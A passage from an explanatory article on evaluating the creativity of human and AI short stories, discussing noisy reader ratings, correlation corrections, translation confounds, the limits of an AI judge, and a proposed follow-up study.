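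Pooling the human and AI stories can't explain the results of the 200-story study. Readers rated the two groups almost equally, so authorship could have shifted a pooled correlation by only about 0.06. Tutone and colleagues also calculated the correlations separately for each group. Among the human stories, the Creativity Index still had little or no relation to the ratings. Among the AI stories, only the distance between sentences had a correlation with the ratings stronger than 0.2, and it was negative.

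A formula that ranks groups of texts correctly may still score single texts poorly. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (Shimorina, 2018) found that the agreement between formulas and people depends on whether researchers compare the average scores of whole systems or the scores of single sentences. In machine translation, agreement is typically good for systems and much weaker for sentences.

### Noisy ratings

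Random error in ratings makes every correlation with them look smaller. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second score)

A formula is perfectly repeatable, so its reliability is 1. For the readers, assume that one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.3. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 2.2 ratings then has a reliability of 0.66 / 1.36, or 0.49. If the Creativity Index and the true average opinion of readers correlated at 0.3, the study would on average find

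0.3 × √(1 × 0.49) = 0.21

Even a perfect measure of readers' opinions would correlate with these ratings at only 0.70. The next table shows the same calculation under other assumptions about a single reader.

| Reliability of one reader | Reliability of 2.2 readers | A true 0.3 appears as | An observed 0.07 implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

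The assumed reliability of 0.3 for one rater may be too high. In HANNA, one of the collections that Marco and colleagues reanalysed, online workers rated more than 1,000 stories. The average of three ratings had a reliability of 0.29 to 0.56, which implies 0.12 to 0.30 for one rater. Some of the noise may also come from inconsistency within each reader. Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026) found in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* that readers' ratings of AI stories, and their agreement with one another, changed substantially when they rated on reflection instead of immediately.

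Noise can therefore explain part, but not most, of the weak result for the Creativity Index. Correcting the observed correlation of 0.07 for noise raises it to about 0.10. With only 200 stories, chance could easily have shifted the observed figure by 0.14 in either direction. At the top of that range, the corrected correlation would be about 0.3. A strong correlation, such as 0.6, would have appeared as about 0.42, which the study would almost certainly have detected.

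However, the correction is weak evidence on its own. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* describes a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. Collecting more ratings is better than using a formula to estimate what they would have shown.

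Noise in the readers' scores also lowers their measured agreement with the AI judge. Correcting for it raises the correlation on human stories from about 0.35 to roughly 0.5, which is moderate. But noise can't explain why Llama gave every AI story a 5, or why its surprise scores were unrelated to the readers'.

### Other limits of the 200-story study

The study's only AI judge was Llama 3.3, used with one prompt, so its results can't show that AI judges in general are useless. Tutone and colleagues chose this open model because other researchers can rerun it, and they acknowledge that stronger commercial models might behave differently.

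Translation is a larger concern. Every story was available in English and Italian, and 105 of the 115 readers were native Italian speakers. The models translated their own stories, while Gemini 3 Pro, which had also written a fifth of the AI stories, translated all the human ones, so anyone who read a human story in Italian read an AI's wording. The translation could have removed clumsy phrasing or distinctive style, which may be one reason readers found the human and AI stories so similar. Reading in translation would also weaken the link between the readers' ratings and any formula that scored the English wording.

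The human and AI stories also answered different prompts, so they differ in subject as well as author. Random selection should make the two sets of prompts about equally inspiring on average, but using different prompts still adds noise to the comparison. The models had to write between 200 and 500 words, a limit the Reddit writers didn't have.

### When disagreement means a broken instrument

The AI judge tested by Lu, Liu and colleagues changed its verdicts when nothing relevant had changed. Asking whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional" produced contradictory verdicts on about 20% of the solutions, and three runs on the same example agreed only about 40% of the time. Llama's creativity scores for AI stories may be perfectly repeatable, but they don't show which stories are better because every story gets a 5.

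If two instruments are each reliable but still disagree after correction for noise, they measure different things. For example, the average ratings that the poets and the students gave the same science-fiction poems had a correlation of 0.22. Correcting for the reliability of each group's ratings raises this only to 0.22 / √(0.83 × 0.94), or 0.25. Error therefore explains almost none of the disagreement, and the two groups were applying different standards.

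The split between experts and lay readers over the 60 models' stories is probably at least partly of this second kind. Random error can shrink a gap relative to the spread of scores, but it can't turn a human lead of 1.25 points into an AI lead of 1.2. The case would be stronger if each panel's ratings predicted something outside the study, such as which stories people finish or editors accept.

A low correlation between a formula and readers' scores, as in the 200-story study, is harder to interpret. The Creativity Index may measure fresh phrasing well but be misnamed, because fresh phrasing may have little to do with how creative a short story seems. To find out, researchers would have to ask readers about the phrasing itself.

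### A study that could separate the causes

Four people and four models from different companies would each write a story for the same 100 prompts within the same word limit, giving 400 human and 400 AI stories. The researchers would need to make sure that people wrote the human stories themselves. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) recorded participants' typing and excluded pasted stories. It also dropped a story about a dragon and a world without pain because several participants had submitted versions of it.

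Lay readers, professional writers and several AI judges would then read the stories in the original language, without labels, and answer the same questions about them. After finishing, the human raters would guess who wrote each story. The researchers would also check each possible cause separately.

| Possible cause | What the researchers would do | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Different qualities | Ask separately about phrasing, plot, surprise and detail | A formula follows one of these ratings but not overall creativity |
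| Wording or idea | Have someone retell 100 of the stories in plain prose with the same plot | Formula scores change a lot and readers' ratings only a little |
| One story or the set | Give some raters one story per prompt and others all eight | Ratings of AI stories fall only among raters who see all eight |
| Use of the scale | Collect marks from 1 to 5 and also choices between two stories | Scorers disagree in their marks but agree in their choices |
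| Pooling | Calculate correlations separately for human and AI stories | A correlation disappears or reverses within each group |
| Noise | Recalculate with 2, 5 and 10 ratings per story | Correlations rise steadily as ratings are added |

Ratings are the main cost. With 400 stories in each group, chance would move a correlation by only about ±0.1. If one reader's reliability is 0.3, each story needs about 10 ratings for their average to reach a reliability of 0.80. That means 8,000 ratings from lay readers alone, 18 times as many as Tutone and colleagues collected. If one reader's reliability is 0.12, the low end of the HANNA figures, each story needs about 30 ratings. A small pilot with 20 people rating the same 40 stories would show which figure is closer before anyone pays for the rest.
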